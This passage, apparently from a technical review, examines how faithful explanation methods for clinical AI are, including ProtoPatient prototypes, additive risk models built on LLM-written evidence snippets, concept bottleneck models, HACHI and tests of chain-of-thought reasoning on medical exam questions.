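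Applying an accuracy penalty throughout training made the passages vague. One source text described a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The verbalizer trained without the penalty placed the event at Loyola Chicago and mentioned UC Berkeley. The one trained with the penalty described an academic event about Korean language or culture, probably at a university. The clinical equivalent would be replacing "warfarin" with "a medication", which is true but of little use to an auditor.

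Bazzani and Mossing also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, plus a weighted average of activations from earlier tokens. Their full set of changes improved most of their test results, but not on the test of whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. Denamganaï used a probe to find such information in two other models, so the passages may omit it.

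Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single guess, and its lowest possible average error depends only on the mean of the activations that fit the passage. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A passage that rules out north and south is informative, but east and west still average to zero, so the lowest possible error does not fall.

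Their method, Flow-NLA, trains the reconstructor to remove noise from an activation using the passage. The reconstructor then has to model the whole range of activations that fit the passage, so a passage earns a reward for ruling out north and south. The passages were about as useful as those from the researchers' own ordinary autoencoders. A smaller share of their claims were unsupported or contradicted, though most still were.

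| Model | Ordinary autoencoder | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 81% | 73% |

Neither change directly checks claims about the model's reasoning. Under Bazzani and Mossing's instructions to the judge, claims about the model's inner state do not affect the reward, because there is no text to check them against. Their accuracy reward could also make some passages less faithful. If a clinical model had mistaken apixaban for warfarin, a passage naming warfarin would accurately report the model's mistake, but the judge would mark it as false because the drug in the note is apixaban.

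## Selecting passages that match patient prototypes

Verbalizers can write passages that mention a drug missing from the patient's record. Copying passages from the record avoids this error. *This Patient Looks Like That Patient* (van Aken, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2022) introduced ProtoPatient, which explains a predicted diagnosis with words from the new patient's note and from an earlier patient's note. The design imitates how doctors compare a new patient with similar ones they have treated. For each diagnosis, the model learns a prototype, a vector that represents a typical patient. It predicts the diagnosis from the distance between the prototype and the new note.

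### From a note to a distance

ProtoPatient reads an admission note and predicts which diagnoses the patient will have at discharge. PubMedBERT, a text network trained on biomedical articles, turns the note into token vectors, and a further layer shortens each vector to 256 numbers. Label-wise attention then works as in CAML: each diagnosis has its own learned attention vector, which weights the tokens before the model averages them. For diagnosis *c*, the distance and the score are

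$$d_c = \lVert \mathbf{v}_c - \mathbf{u}_c \rVert_2, \qquad \hat{y}_c = \sigma(-d_c)$$

Here **v**꜀ is the weighted average, used as the note's vector for the diagnosis, and **u**꜀ is the prototype. The logistic function σ gives shorter distances higher scores. Each prototype starts as the average vector of the training patients with the diagnosis. Training then adjusts it, along with the rest of the network, to separate patients with the diagnosis from those without it.

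Suppose the model predicts only two diagnoses, and a note contains the tokens "breathless", "swelling" and "cough", with vectors (2, 2), (4, 0) and (0, 3).

| | Heart failure | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Weights of the three tokens | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 |
| Note's vector | (3.2, 0.7) | (1.0, 2.4) |
| Prototype | (3.5, 0.3) | (0.1, 3.6) |
| Distance | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Score | 0.38 | 0.18 |

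The model ranks heart failure first because the note is closer to that prototype. The score of 0.38 does not mean a 38% chance, because a distance is never negative and so even a perfect match scores only 0.5.

### Which earlier patient the doctor sees

ProtoPatient highlights the new note's most heavily weighted tokens, in this example "swelling" for heart failure. It also displays the training patient whose vector is closest to the prototype. This choice does not depend on the new patient, so ProtoPatient displays the same training patient for everyone with the same predicted diagnosis.

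In the example, one earlier patient's heart failure vector might be (3.8, −0.1) and another's (3.2, 0.9). ProtoPatient displays the first because it is closer to the prototype (0.5 away, compared with 0.67), even though the second is closer to the new patient (0.2 away, compared with 1.0).

The distance to the prototype fully determines the score, but the displayed patient only stands in for the prototype. Deleting that patient's record after training would change the explanation but not the score. ProtoPNet, the image model that inspired ProtoPatient, avoids this mismatch by replacing each prototype during training with the vector of the nearest real image patch. ProtoLens, a general text classifier described in *Advancing Interpretability in Text Classification through Prototype Learning* (2024), similarly aligns its prototypes with real training sentences.

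The display can also suggest comparisons that the model never made. In a published example, arrows link phrases about a pedestrian hit by a bicycle, including "coma score 9", to phrases from an earlier note, including "with a gcs of 10" (GCS is the Glasgow Coma Scale). In the equations, the model averages all the weighted tokens into one vector and measures one distance, without comparing individual phrases.

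### Accuracy

Van Aken and colleagues used 48,745 admission notes from 37,320 MIMIC-III patients. They made the notes from discharge summaries, keeping only the sections with information known at admission. The patients had an average of 11 diagnoses each, out of 1,266. The table gives averages over all diagnoses.

| Model | AUROC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| HAN, an older attention network | 0.834 | 0.136 |
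| PubMedBERT | 0.835 | 0.134 |
| PubMedBERT with label-wise attention, 256 numbers per vector | 0.847 | 0.172 |
| Prototypes without label-wise attention | 0.819 | 0.099 |
| ProtoPatient | 0.869 | 0.212 |
| ProtoPatient, attention initialised with informative words | 0.879 | 0.179 |

ProtoPatient beat every baseline, with the largest gains for diagnoses that had at most 50 training examples. On 1,118 notes from another source, its AUROC across five diagnoses was 0.874, compared with 0.821 for PubMedBERT. A model can therefore use prototypes to explain its predictions without losing accuracy.

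The prototypes account for only part of ProtoPatient's performance. Without label-wise attention, they did worse than plain PubMedBERT. With 768-dimensional vectors, ProtoPatient scored 0.836, slightly below the 0.841 of an ordinary classifier with the same attention.

### Testing the highlights

To test faithfulness, van Aken and colleagues masked the most highlighted 10% of tokens, then 20%, and so on, and recorded how far the AUROC fell. A steep fall suggests the model relied on those tokens. For sepsis, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia, the fall was steeper with ProtoPatient's highlights than with those of LIME and three other methods.

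However, they ran the other methods on PubMedBERT, not on ProtoPatient. ProtoPatient may lose accuracy faster when words are missing, whichever method selects them. Running LIME on ProtoPatient would have been a fairer comparison, particularly since researchers dispute whether attention weights explain predictions. The test also covered only the highlights, not the displayed patient.

Two doctors then reviewed 20 notes with 203 diagnoses. For the 23 main diagnoses, they judged that the earlier patient showed typical signs in 21 cases and was helpful in 17. The unhelpful cases included very rare conditions and earlier patients who differed strongly from the new one. Such differences are predictable because the earlier patient is chosen without regard to the new one.

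They also rated the highlights for every diagnosis.

| Outcome of the prediction | Diagnoses | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly predicted | 88 | 78 (89%) |
| Predicted but not recorded | 71 | 50 (70%) |
| Recorded but not predicted | 44 | 22 (50%) |

Most of the false alarms came with relevant highlights, so a sensible highlight is weak evidence that a prediction is right. Some false alarms may still have been reasonable warnings. For example, obesity raises the risk of developing diabetes.

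### Close for a reason the reader cannot see

Token vectors also reflect the surrounding text, so when "swelling" is highlighted in two notes, their vectors may be close mainly because staff filled in the same admission template. The display may also omit a nearby "no" that reverses the meaning.

Averaging token vectors can also hide why two notes match. The average of equal numbers of tokens at (4, 0) and (0, 4) is (2, 2), which is also the vector for "breathless", so two notes can match exactly without sharing any highlighted words.

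Research on images has found similar problems. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) shows that crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts can mislead ProtoPNet. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski et al., 2025), a survey of prototype models, describes a skin lesion classifier with prototypes for coloured patches that appeared only in photographs of benign lesions.

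Asking a language model to describe what two passages have in common would not solve this. Elhadri and colleagues warn that when a vision-language model writes such descriptions for images, they reflect what that model detects and may not match the classifier's reasons. They suggest making controlled changes to the input instead. For ProtoPatient, researchers could keep the highlighted words, edit the rest of the note and measure its distance to the prototype again. If changing a template heading altered that distance as much as deleting "swelling" did, the display would be leaving out an important reason.

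### The privacy cost of a real patient

*Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) recommends prototypes that correspond to real patients, so that doctors can see an actual record. But the patient whose record is shown does not benefit from the disclosure. *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis* (2021) argues that a privacy-protected example must hide the patient's identity while remaining understandable and preserving the evidence for the decision.

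If ProtoPatient displays one patient per diagnosis, it exposes at most 1,266 people, but it shows each of them to every doctor who gets that prediction. When only one training patient had a rare disease, ProtoPatient will probably display that patient, and colleagues might recognise the case even without a name.

*On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (2019) measured a related risk for explanations that list the training records with the most influence on a prediction. The researchers trained a readmission model on 2,000 records of diabetic patients and requested an explanation for each record. When the explanation listed five records, it included the record being explained 63% of the time. In those cases, anyone who already had a copy of the patient's data could confirm that the patient was in the training set. The figure was 100% for children under ten, although each sample had only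 about four of them.

Hiding examples to protect privacy can make the explanation less faithful. *ProtoMedAgent* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and colleagues, 2026) diagnoses bone disease from scans and risk factors, and has a language model write a report from cards that describe the matching prototypes. A privacy filter hides a card unless at least five entries share its coarse description and their sensitive details vary enough. It hid 22 of 54 cards, mostly those with rare or identifying combinations.

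The hidden prototypes still contribute to the diagnosis, so a report on an unusual patient may omit the comparison that most influenced it. The paper's faithfulness score would not detect this omission, because it measures only whether reports agree with the evidence available to the language model. By that measure, 91% of the stated comparisons were correct, compared with 46% for a standard system. The filter's protection was also incomplete, since a simulated attack could still link 34.5% of outputs to the right source record, compared with 39.3% for the standard system.

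### Thousands of diagnoses

Storing a prototype for every medical code takes little memory. ProtoPatient needs two vectors of 256 numbers per diagnosis, or about 4 million numbers for the 7,942 ICD-10 codes in MIMIC-IV, compared with 110 million in PLM-ICD's text network. Training is more demanding because the model computes a separate note vector for each diagnosis.

A shortage of patients is harder to overcome. In *Robust Conformal Prediction for Infrequent Classes*, Papaioannou, Jäger and colleagues (2026) retrained ProtoPatient to predict the main diagnosis from MIMIC notes. In their largest label set, 891 of the 1,054 diagnoses together accounted for only 20% of patients.

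They used the distance to each prototype to produce a list of possible diagnoses that should include the true one 90% of the time. This requires a maximum distance for each diagnosis, which they estimated from 1,000 patients set aside. The lists included the true diagnosis 93% of the time for diagnoses that at least ten of these patients had, but only 63% of the time for rarer ones. Using the same maximum distance for rare diagnoses of the same body system raised the 63% to 83%, but the average list then had 68 diagnoses, too many to guide a doctor. Setting aside more patients would probably help, so the prototypes are not the only cause of this problem.

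One prototype cannot represent all the ways a common disease such as heart failure appears. *Boosting Long-Tail Data Classification with Sparse Prototypical Networks* (Figueroa, 2024) presents S-Proto, which learns several prototypes per diagnosis and uses only the one that best matches the new note, so the displayed patient can vary from note to note. The model's documentation (DATEXIS, *S-Proto*) reports that S-Proto's faithfulness is comparable to ProtoPatient's and that medical professionals often recognised the prototypes as meaningful disease subtypes. But five prototypes for each of 7,942 codes would make nearly 40,000, far more than experts could review.

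### Prototypes and similar patients since 2025

Few researchers have applied prototypes to text. Of the 53 papers from 2019 to 2025 in Elhadri and colleagues' survey, 42 are about images and two are about text. Recent medical systems mostly use other data, such as health records in *ProtoEHR* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) and tables of test results in *An interpretable prototype parts-based neural network for medical tabular data* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026).

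In *ProtoSSL* (2026), seven final-year medical students judged whether electrocardiogram prototypes were good examples of their diagnoses. A more accurate model's prototypes met that standard less consistently, so choosing a model by accuracy alone may give doctors worse examples. This may also apply to text models.

*Beyond Traditional Diagnostics* (2025) applies prototypes to text in which patients describe their symptoms. After predicting a disease, the system asks a language model to explain the prediction using the patient's description and related facts from a medical knowledge graph. The resulting passage may be medically sound, but it is not evidence of why the prototypes led to the prediction.

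Another approach skips prototypes and puts similar patients' notes and outcomes directly into a language model's prompt. *Similar patients make language models predict death less often, not better* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,666 MIMIC-IV records of cancer patients, 16% of whom died within 90 days of discharge. Qwen3-8B used discharge summaries to predict whether each patient would die in that period.

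| Prompt | Average AUROC | Patients predicted to die | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's note alone | 0.858 | 36% | 75.1% |
| With five random patients | 0.809 | 18% | 82.7% |
| With five similar patients | 0.818 | 18% | 82.8% |

The examples made the model worse at ranking patients by risk. They raised accuracy only because the model had predicted too many deaths without them, and using the note alone with a better threshold raised accuracy further, to 86.5%. A stronger search method made similar patients more useful as examples than random ones, but the model still ranked patients best with the note alone.

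The model's answers tracked the number of deaths among the five similar patients it was given as examples. Shuffling the outcomes among those patients did not detectably worsen the ranking, although in 48% of cases all five had the same outcome, so shuffling changed nothing. A doctor who saw these patients beside the prediction would probably assume that their resemblance to the new patient had shaped it, but the number who had died explained it better.

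## Predicting risk from evidence written by a language model

ProtoPatient averages a note's token vectors before comparing them with a prototype, so readers can't trace its score to a single phrase. An additive model scores each piece of text separately and combines the scores with simple arithmetic. *Towards Reducing Diagnostic Errors with Interpretable Risk Prediction* (McInerney, Flynn and colleagues, 2024) presents an additive model for intensive care patients. A language model reads a patient's earlier notes and writes short evidence snippets. A smaller network then scores each snippet as evidence for or against three diagnoses: cancer, pneumonia and pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs). The language model writes the snippets first and the network calculates the prediction from them, whereas a chat model writes its reasoning beside its answer.

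### Doctors' questions as features

The method builds on two studies from 2023 by overlapping teams. In one of them, McInerney, van de Meent and colleagues (2023), in *CHiLL*, let a doctor define a model's features in plain English. A radiologist wrote 105 yes/no questions about chest X-ray reports, such as whether the patient has an enlarged heart. Flan-T5-XXL, an open language model with 11 billion parameters, answers each question, and a logistic regression uses the answers to predict 12 labels, including pneumonia and fractures:

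$$f_n = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes})+P(\text{no})}, \qquad p = \sigma\Big(b+\sum_n w_n f_n\Big)$$

Here *P*(yes) is the probability that Flan-T5's next word after question *n* is "yes", *w*ₙ is the question's learned weight, and *b* is a constant. If "yes" has a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.2, the feature is 0.75.

Researchers call this kind of design a concept bottleneck model, because all the information used in the prediction must pass through a list of concepts that people can read. CHiLL starts with a description of each feature, so researchers don't have to find one afterward, as they do with a sparse autoencoder. However, Flan-T5's answers may not follow the description.

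The weights are easy to check against medical knowledge. The radiologist had marked in advance which questions should matter for each label, and those questions tended to get larger weights, with an average AUROC of 0.67. A dark area at the top of a lung suggests air around the lung, which can make part of it collapse, but in the model this evidence lowered the predicted chance of a collapse. McInerney and colleagues suspect that radiologists who find the air, which is more urgent, often don't go on to report the collapse.

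CHiLL was less accurate than ClinicalBERT and a word-count model that used 30,000 words, but more accurate than a word-count model limited to 100 words. Rounding CHiLL's features to yes or no lowered its AUROC by 0.02–0.09, depending on the task. The researchers conclude that Flan-T5's uncertainty is informative.

A less welcome explanation is that the decimals carry information beyond the answer to the question. Feng, Kothari and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors*, point out that a model asked whether a bird has a grey breast may return 0.2 because the breast is blue, where a person would answer 0. They consider this leakage worst when the concepts and the final prediction are trained together, which CHiLL avoids. Replacing each number with a vector makes the problem worse. *ShifaMind* (2026), a concept bottleneck for ICD-10 coding, notes that this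 gives the model more capacity but makes the concepts harder to inspect.

A readable question can also explain nothing. For example, "Is the patient at risk of death?" would help predict mortality but only restates the task.

### Evidence that was not in the record

CHiLL reduces each answer to a number, whereas *Retrieving Evidence from EHRs with LLMs* (Ahsan, McInerney and colleagues, 2023) has the model write out the evidence. A first prompt asks whether the note indicates that the patient has a condition or is at risk of it. A second prompt asks why, but only if the model answered yes. When a single prompt asked for both the answer and the explanation, Flan-T5 correctly answered no for only 3 of 40 notes about patients without the condition. With two prompts, it answered no for all 40.

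Three radiologists reviewed the evidence for 16 patient-diagnosis pairs and found that Flan-T5 had invented 9.4% of its snippets, while Mistral-Instruct, a smaller model, had invented 4.9%. Some of the invented snippets were what a doctor would expect to read. For a patient with suspected demyelination (damage to the insulation around nerves), Flan-T5 reported numbness and tingling in the arms and legs, which the note did not mention.

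The models' confidence, measured as the probability that a model assigned to its snippet, separated invented from real evidence with an AUROC above 0.9, so Ahsan and colleagues suggest withholding snippets with low confidence. However, the sample contained few invented snippets, and this filter would miss any error that a model makes confidently.

The prompts are also one-sided, because the model is asked only for reasons to suspect the condition. In the demyelination case, the radiologist preferred an older search method that copies sentences from the notes. It had found a pathology report indicating that the patient had a brain tumour instead.

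### From snippets to a predicted risk

McInerney and colleagues' 2024 model uses the same two prompts. For each note, Flan-T5 looks for evidence of the three diagnoses and of risk factors that a clinician listed, such as smoking or trouble swallowing. ClinicalBERT turns each snippet into a vector **e**ⱼ. For diagnosis *i* and *E* snippets, the risk is

$$p_i = \sigma\Big(b_i + \frac{1}{E}\sum_{j=1}^{E} v_{ij}\Big), \qquad v_{ij} = \mathbf{w}_i\cdot\mathbf{e}_j$$

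The vote *v*ᵢⱼ is the product of the snippet's vector and a vector **w**ᵢ that the model learns for the diagnosis. The constant *b*ᵢ is set to the log odds of the diagnosis in the training population rather than learned, so a patient with no evidence either way gets the average risk. A hospital where the disease is rarer could lower *b*ᵢ and keep the votes, provided the evidence means the same there.

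Suppose 20% of patients have pneumonia, so *b* is ln(0.2/0.8), or −1.39. One snippet reports a new shadow in the right lung and has a vote of +2. Another attributes the patient's wheezing to asthma and has a vote of −0.5. The average vote is 0.75, and adding it to *b* gives −0.64, which corresponds to a risk of about 35%.

Now Flan-T5 finds a third snippet, about back pain, because back pain is on the list of risk factors for cancer. The model uses every snippet for every diagnosis, so although this snippet's vote for pneumonia is zero, it lowers the average vote to 0.5 and the risk of pneumonia to about 29%.

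Additive models usually sum their scores, so a score of zero doesn't change the total. McInerney and colleagues averaged the scores instead because this worked better when the number of snippets varied between patients. Averaging makes the display harder to interpret, because the risk shown beside each snippet is what the model would predict from that snippet alone, which differs from the snippet's effect on the overall prediction.

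| Snippet | Vote | Risk from this snippet alone | Total risk if it is removed (29% with all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New shadow in the right lung | +2 | 65% | 16% |
| Wheezing due to asthma | −0.5 | 13% | 40% |
| Back pain | 0 | 20% | 35% |

According to the display, back pain leaves the risk at the average of 20%. In fact it lowers this patient's risk by six percentage points. In general, if *m* is the average vote, including snippet *j* changes the log odds by

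$$\frac{v_j - m}{E-1}$$

so a snippet raises the risk only if its vote is above the average of the others. Evidence in favour of a diagnosis can therefore count against it. If the only snippet has a vote of +2 and the model adds one with a vote of +1, the display gives the new snippet a risk of 40%, twice the average, but the total falls from 65% to 53%. Repetition matters too. Staff often copy text from one note to the next, and if the shadow in the lung produces two identical snippets beside the one about asthma, the risk rises from 35% to 45%.

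Averaging may also explain why the votes looked too large. If one snippet among 20 is informative and the others have votes of zero, its vote must be about 28 to raise the risk from 20% to 50%. The display would show a risk of nearly 100% for that snippet alone. McInerney and colleagues noticed such inflated votes and suspected averaging, among other causes. They told the clinicians in their study to judge mainly the direction of the votes. The display could instead show how much the total changes when a snippet is left out, which takes only arithmetic.

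### Which snippets the doctor sees

A long record can yield more snippets than a doctor has time to read, so the model ranks them by the average of their squared votes over the *Q* diagnoses:

$$\text{rank score}_j = \frac{1}{Q}\sum_{i=1}^{Q} v_{ij}^2$$

Squaring the votes treats evidence for and against a diagnosis alike, and it favours snippets with a strong vote on one diagnosis. A snippet with votes of +2, 0 and 0 scores 1.33 and ranks above one with votes of +1, +1 and +1, which scores 1. Snippets with votes near zero come last, so a doctor will probably not see the many irrelevant ones that keep the predicted risk low.

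### Labels from later notes

To train the votes, McInerney and colleagues needed to know which patients turned out to have each disease and when their doctors became sure of it. ICD codes are unreliable and are recorded only at the end of the stay, so the researchers split each record at a random point and had Flan-T5 search the later notes for confident diagnoses. They used three prompts to ask whether a note contained one, what it was, and which diagnostic terms described it. A program then matched the terms to the three diseases.

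An early version of the last prompt sometimes produced a pneumonia label when the note had ruled pneumonia out. The researchers fixed this by allowing the answer "none". Clinicians then checked the extracted diagnoses and judged about 80% or more of them correct for each disease. They did not look for diagnoses that Flan-T5 had missed, and patients whose diagnoses were missed count as free of the disease in training.

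Flan-T5 writes both the evidence and the labels. If it tends to misread a phrase the same way before and after the split, the votes will reward the misreading, and the test won't penalise it because it uses the same labels.

### Accuracy and the clinicians' verdict

The table compares the additive model with networks that read all the text at once. "Recall" is the share of labelled diagnoses that the model predicted.

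| Text used | Model | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes | ClinicalBERT | 0.756 | 17% |
| Notes | Clinical-Longformer | 0.796 | 29% |
| Notes, one vote per sentence | Additive | 0.795 | 21% |
| Snippets | ClinicalBERT | 0.740 | 23% |
| Snippets | Additive | 0.733 | 15% |

Scoring each piece of text separately barely lowered AUROC, though the additive models missed more cases than the best network given the same text. Replacing the notes' sentences with Flan-T5's snippets lowered the additive model's AUROC by about 0.06.

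However, the snippets were more useful to read. Four clinicians reviewed 24 patient records. They spent about three minutes on each patient's notes, estimated the likelihood of each diagnosis, and then rated the top-ranked evidence.

| Evidence | Ranked by | Rated useful or very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets | Votes | 20 of 53 (38%) |
| Sentences from the notes | Votes | 13 of 56 (23%) |
| Snippets | Flan-T5's confidence | 10 of 55 (18%) |

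With so few ratings, the difference between snippets and sentences could be due to chance. Another clinician check also weakens the result. Of the 42 rated snippets that Flan-T5 had worded itself, five were wholly or partly invented. Four of those five came from the ranking by votes, and clinicians had rated three of the four useful. One read "The patient has a history of heart failure", but the note, which seemed to be cut off, mentioned only a bypass operation.

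The vote depends only on the snippet, not the note, so an invented history of heart failure gets the same vote as a real one. If the ranking favours strong votes, dramatic inventions may rank highest. Ranking by confidence showed the clinicians only one invented snippet, but also the fewest useful snippets.

The clinicians said they had already seen all four of these invented claims in the patient's notes. McInerney and colleagues suggest that some had been true at another time, such as a bleeding colon lesion that the patient no longer had. The clinicians may also have misremembered, since a plausible claim can easily seem familiar.

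In seven cases, a clinician changed an estimate after reading the evidence. Two changes were towards a diagnosis that later appeared in the record, and both followed snippets ranked by confidence. Two other changes followed snippets ranked by votes, and neither matched a label. In one of these, the clinician raised the likelihood of cancer after reading that the patient had a history of "CLL", the usual abbreviation for chronic lymphocytic leukaemia. CLL is a cancer, so the label was probably wrong.

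### Two links with different evidence

The model generates snippets from the notes, then predicts risk from the snippets. The second step is open to inspection, since anyone who has the snippets and their votes can recalculate the risk exactly. ClinicalBERT, which produces the votes, is itself a neural network, but each vote depends on one short text, so an auditor can change a word and see how the vote changes. Adding "no" before "history of heart failure" should reverse the vote or at least shrink it.

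ClinicalBERT receives each snippet together with its date and the query that produced it. If Flan-T5 finds a cough when queried about pneumonia, the snippet is labeled "pneumonia (diagnosis)". The snippet's vote may therefore depend partly on Flan-T5's yes answer to the pneumonia question, not just on the cough. Researchers could test this by changing the query while keeping the snippet the same.

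No such arithmetic links the notes to the snippets. Billions of internal calculations determine what Flan-T5 mentions, and the snippet doesn't explain the selection. A doctor can catch an invented detail by comparing the snippet with its note, but an omission leaves nothing in the snippet to check. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patient records. Among the inaccuracies they reported, missing or confusing information was more common than invented information. In one summary, a patient's narrowed heart valve was described as "severe" when the record had "moderate", an error that would probably change the vote too.

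Readable evidence does not guarantee that a reader can see how a model gets from the evidence to its prediction. *ClinStructor* (K, Thirukovalluru and Carlson, 2025) has a language model answer the same 50 questions about every admission note, then fine-tunes a second language model to predict death from all the answers together. The best AUROC was 0.860 or 0.869, depending on which model wrote the answers, compared with 0.889 and 0.882 for models trained on the full notes. A hospital can remove a question about race or check an answer about blood pressure, but the second model can combine the answers in any way, and its output doesn't show how much each one contributed to the predicted risk.

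It is also unclear how often people would correct a wrong snippet. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, tested concept bottleneck models with 705 members of the public, who sorted emails into honest and fraudulent or told two species of sparrow apart. Those who could edit the concepts changed only 22% of the wrong ones for emails and 33% for birds, and about a third of them never edited any. Participants who edited the bird concepts identified 86% of the birds correctly, compared with 79% for people who saw only the model's answer, but those who chose to edit may also have been more careful. Snippets are harder to check than the bird concepts because they have to be compared with a long record.

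### Questions that clinicians revise

*Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes HACHI, a more recent method that asks fewer questions and lets clinicians revise them. A language model proposes yes/no questions, answers them for every patient and keeps those that best improve a small linear model. A team of clinicians and data scientists then reviews the result, changes the instructions and runs the search again.

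HACHI extends the team's 2024 method, which ran the search without clinicians. That method added four questions about clinical notes to a hospital's existing readmission model and raised its AUROC from 0.60 to 0.64. The gain is uncertain because the test had only 500 patients.

The main example of HACHI predicts brain injury in children who come to an emergency department after a blow to the head.

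| Round | AUROC | What the team noticed | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | One question asked about bleeding in the brain, which doctors usually learn from a scan. Another asked whether the note mentioned a coma score | Removed patients who already had scan results, and required questions about the patient |
| 2 | 0.90 | A normal coma score raised the predicted risk | Accepted only weights with the sign that the language model expected |
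| 3 | 0.90 | The AUROC was 0.93 at one hospital site and 0.71 at the other | Gave both sites equal weight in training |
| 4 | 0.91 | The AUROCs at the two sites were 0.93 and 0.80 | Stopped |

The first round had the highest score but the least acceptable reasons. The team could see the problem immediately because the five questions were readable. The final model uses questions about loss of consciousness, altered mental state, headache, head trauma and a normal gait.

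Two of the repairs are only partial. The new questions begin "Does the note mention the patient having", so the answer still depends on what staff chose to write. A doctor who never tests a child's gait, for example, will not record that it is normal. The rule about signs makes every weight look sensible without showing why some did not. It would have rejected CHiLL's question about the dark area in the lung, and a clue to how radiologists write their reports would have been lost.

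The second example predicts kidney injury after surgery from notes written before the operation. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.73 over three rounds, mostly after the team noticed that the questions ignored the type of operation. The team could see results on held-out patients between rounds, so the final figure may be too high. On patients from a later period, which are a fairer test, the AUROC rose from 0.61 to 0.76.

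With so few questions, a hospital may not need the language model after training. Feng and colleagues propose that clinicians answer the questions at the bedside, which would remove the opaque language model from daily use. But the weights would still come from the language model's answers, and the study did not test them with clinicians' answers.

### Summaries that contain a verdict

In *LLMs can construct powerful representations and streamline sample-efficient supervised learning*, Demirel, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested how much predictions improve when the language model also interprets the evidence. Their 15 prediction tasks used coded hospital records and no clinical notes. For each patient, GPT-5 mini wrote a summary with risk factors, protective factors and an overall assessment. An embedding model turned the summary into a vector, from which a logistic regression made the prediction.

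With ten training patients per outcome, the summaries reached an average AUROC of 0.70, compared with about 0.61 for a plain listing of the record. With all the training data, the figures were 0.77 and 0.70. The researchers then removed the interpretation from the summaries, keeping only the facts. This reduced accuracy noticeably when there were few training patients, but hardly at all with the full data.

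In the small samples, part of the prediction came from the language model's own risk assessment. One example summary lists a falling sodium level and a new diuretic, then ends by saying that the patient's risk of low sodium is elevated. A reader would take the sodium level and the drug as the reasons for a high score, but the classifier may have responded mainly to the last sentence. The embedding covers the whole summary, so there are no separate scores for each statement to show which one mattered.

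McInerney and colleagues' snippets can also contain conclusions about a patient's risk. One snippet that changed a clinician's mind described an irregular heart rhythm and ended "The patient is at risk of pulmonary edema." Their additive model gives the whole snippet a single score, and deleting that sentence would show how much of the score came from the heart rhythm.

Demirel and colleagues also tried to make the first link easier to inspect. A language model reads the records of 40 patients and writes a fixed template, called a global rubric, of the facts to extract for a task. A second model then writes an ordinary computer program that fills in the template for each patient without using a language model. Templates filled in by the program gave nearly the same AUROC as those filled in by a language model. An auditor can read the program line by line and see exactly why a value is missing.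 The program works because coded records have a regular format, with each sodium result under the same heading. In a clinical note, a falling sodium level might appear as "Na drifting down, recheck in am", and such a program could easily miss it.

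## Whether a faithful passage justifies a medical decision

An auditor can read every weight in an additive model and still not know whether its predictions have a sound medical basis. Suppose a model uses nursing notes from an intensive care unit to estimate each patient's risk of dying in hospital, and one of its latents is described as "a chaplain visited the patient". *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a real mortality model, built from MIMIC-III records, in which a priest's visit strongly predicted imminent death.

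A doctor who sees that description beside a risk score will probably conclude that the latent responds to chaplains' visits, that it changed this patient's score, and that a visit is a good reason to expect the patient to die. Each of these claims can be true while the next is false.

One patient's note records a chaplain's visit and also says "comfort measures only", which means that staff have stopped trying to cure the illness. The latent for chaplain visits is active and its description is right, but ablating it leaves the predicted risk of death at 0.97, because "comfort measures only" is enough to keep the risk that high. For a second patient, who has pneumonia, ablation lowers the risk from 0.40 to 0.25, so the visit did raise the prediction, but it is still a poor reason to expect death. The patient may have asked to pray, or the chaplain may visit the whole ward on Sundays. If a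 nurse called the chaplain because the patient seemed to be dying, the score partly reflects the nurse's opinion, and a doctor who treats it as new evidence counts that opinion twice.

| Claim | Test | Result that would refute the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The latent responds to chaplains' visits | Run the model on new notes, including near misses | The latent also activates on "declined chaplain visit" |
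| The latent changed this patient's score | Ablate the latent and rerun the model | The risk stays the same |
| A visit is a sound reason to expect death | Compare equally ill patients with and without a visit, at several hospitals | Visited patients die no more often than the others |

The third claim also depends on the decision. A chaplain's visit might be adequate evidence for forecasting how many patients in a unit will die next month, but not for withholding treatment from an individual patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* warns that if visiting habits changed, the model could misjudge survival and lead staff to act too slowly or unnecessarily.

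A latent can also affect predictions even if its name is wrong. The latent that Mu and Chen called "COPD exacerbation" raised predicted risks, although it was probably misnamed.

### Removing the reasons a model gives

A language model that answers medical questions can also write out its reasons, usually step by step, which researchers call chain-of-thought reasoning. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 1,000 papers on the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Of the 35 about medical AI, 14 relied on the written reasoning as a true account of the model's computation.

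*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested such reasoning in ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 multiple-choice questions from MedQA, a set in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Each model gave an answer and up to five reasons, and quoted the words in the question that supported each reason. The researchers then blacked out one of these quotations at a time and asked the question again. Only 10–12% of the removals changed the answer.

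| Model | Accuracy, full question | Right answers spoiled by a removal | Wrong answers corrected by a removal | Accuracy after a removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 5% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 11% | 14% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 9% | 22% | 84% |

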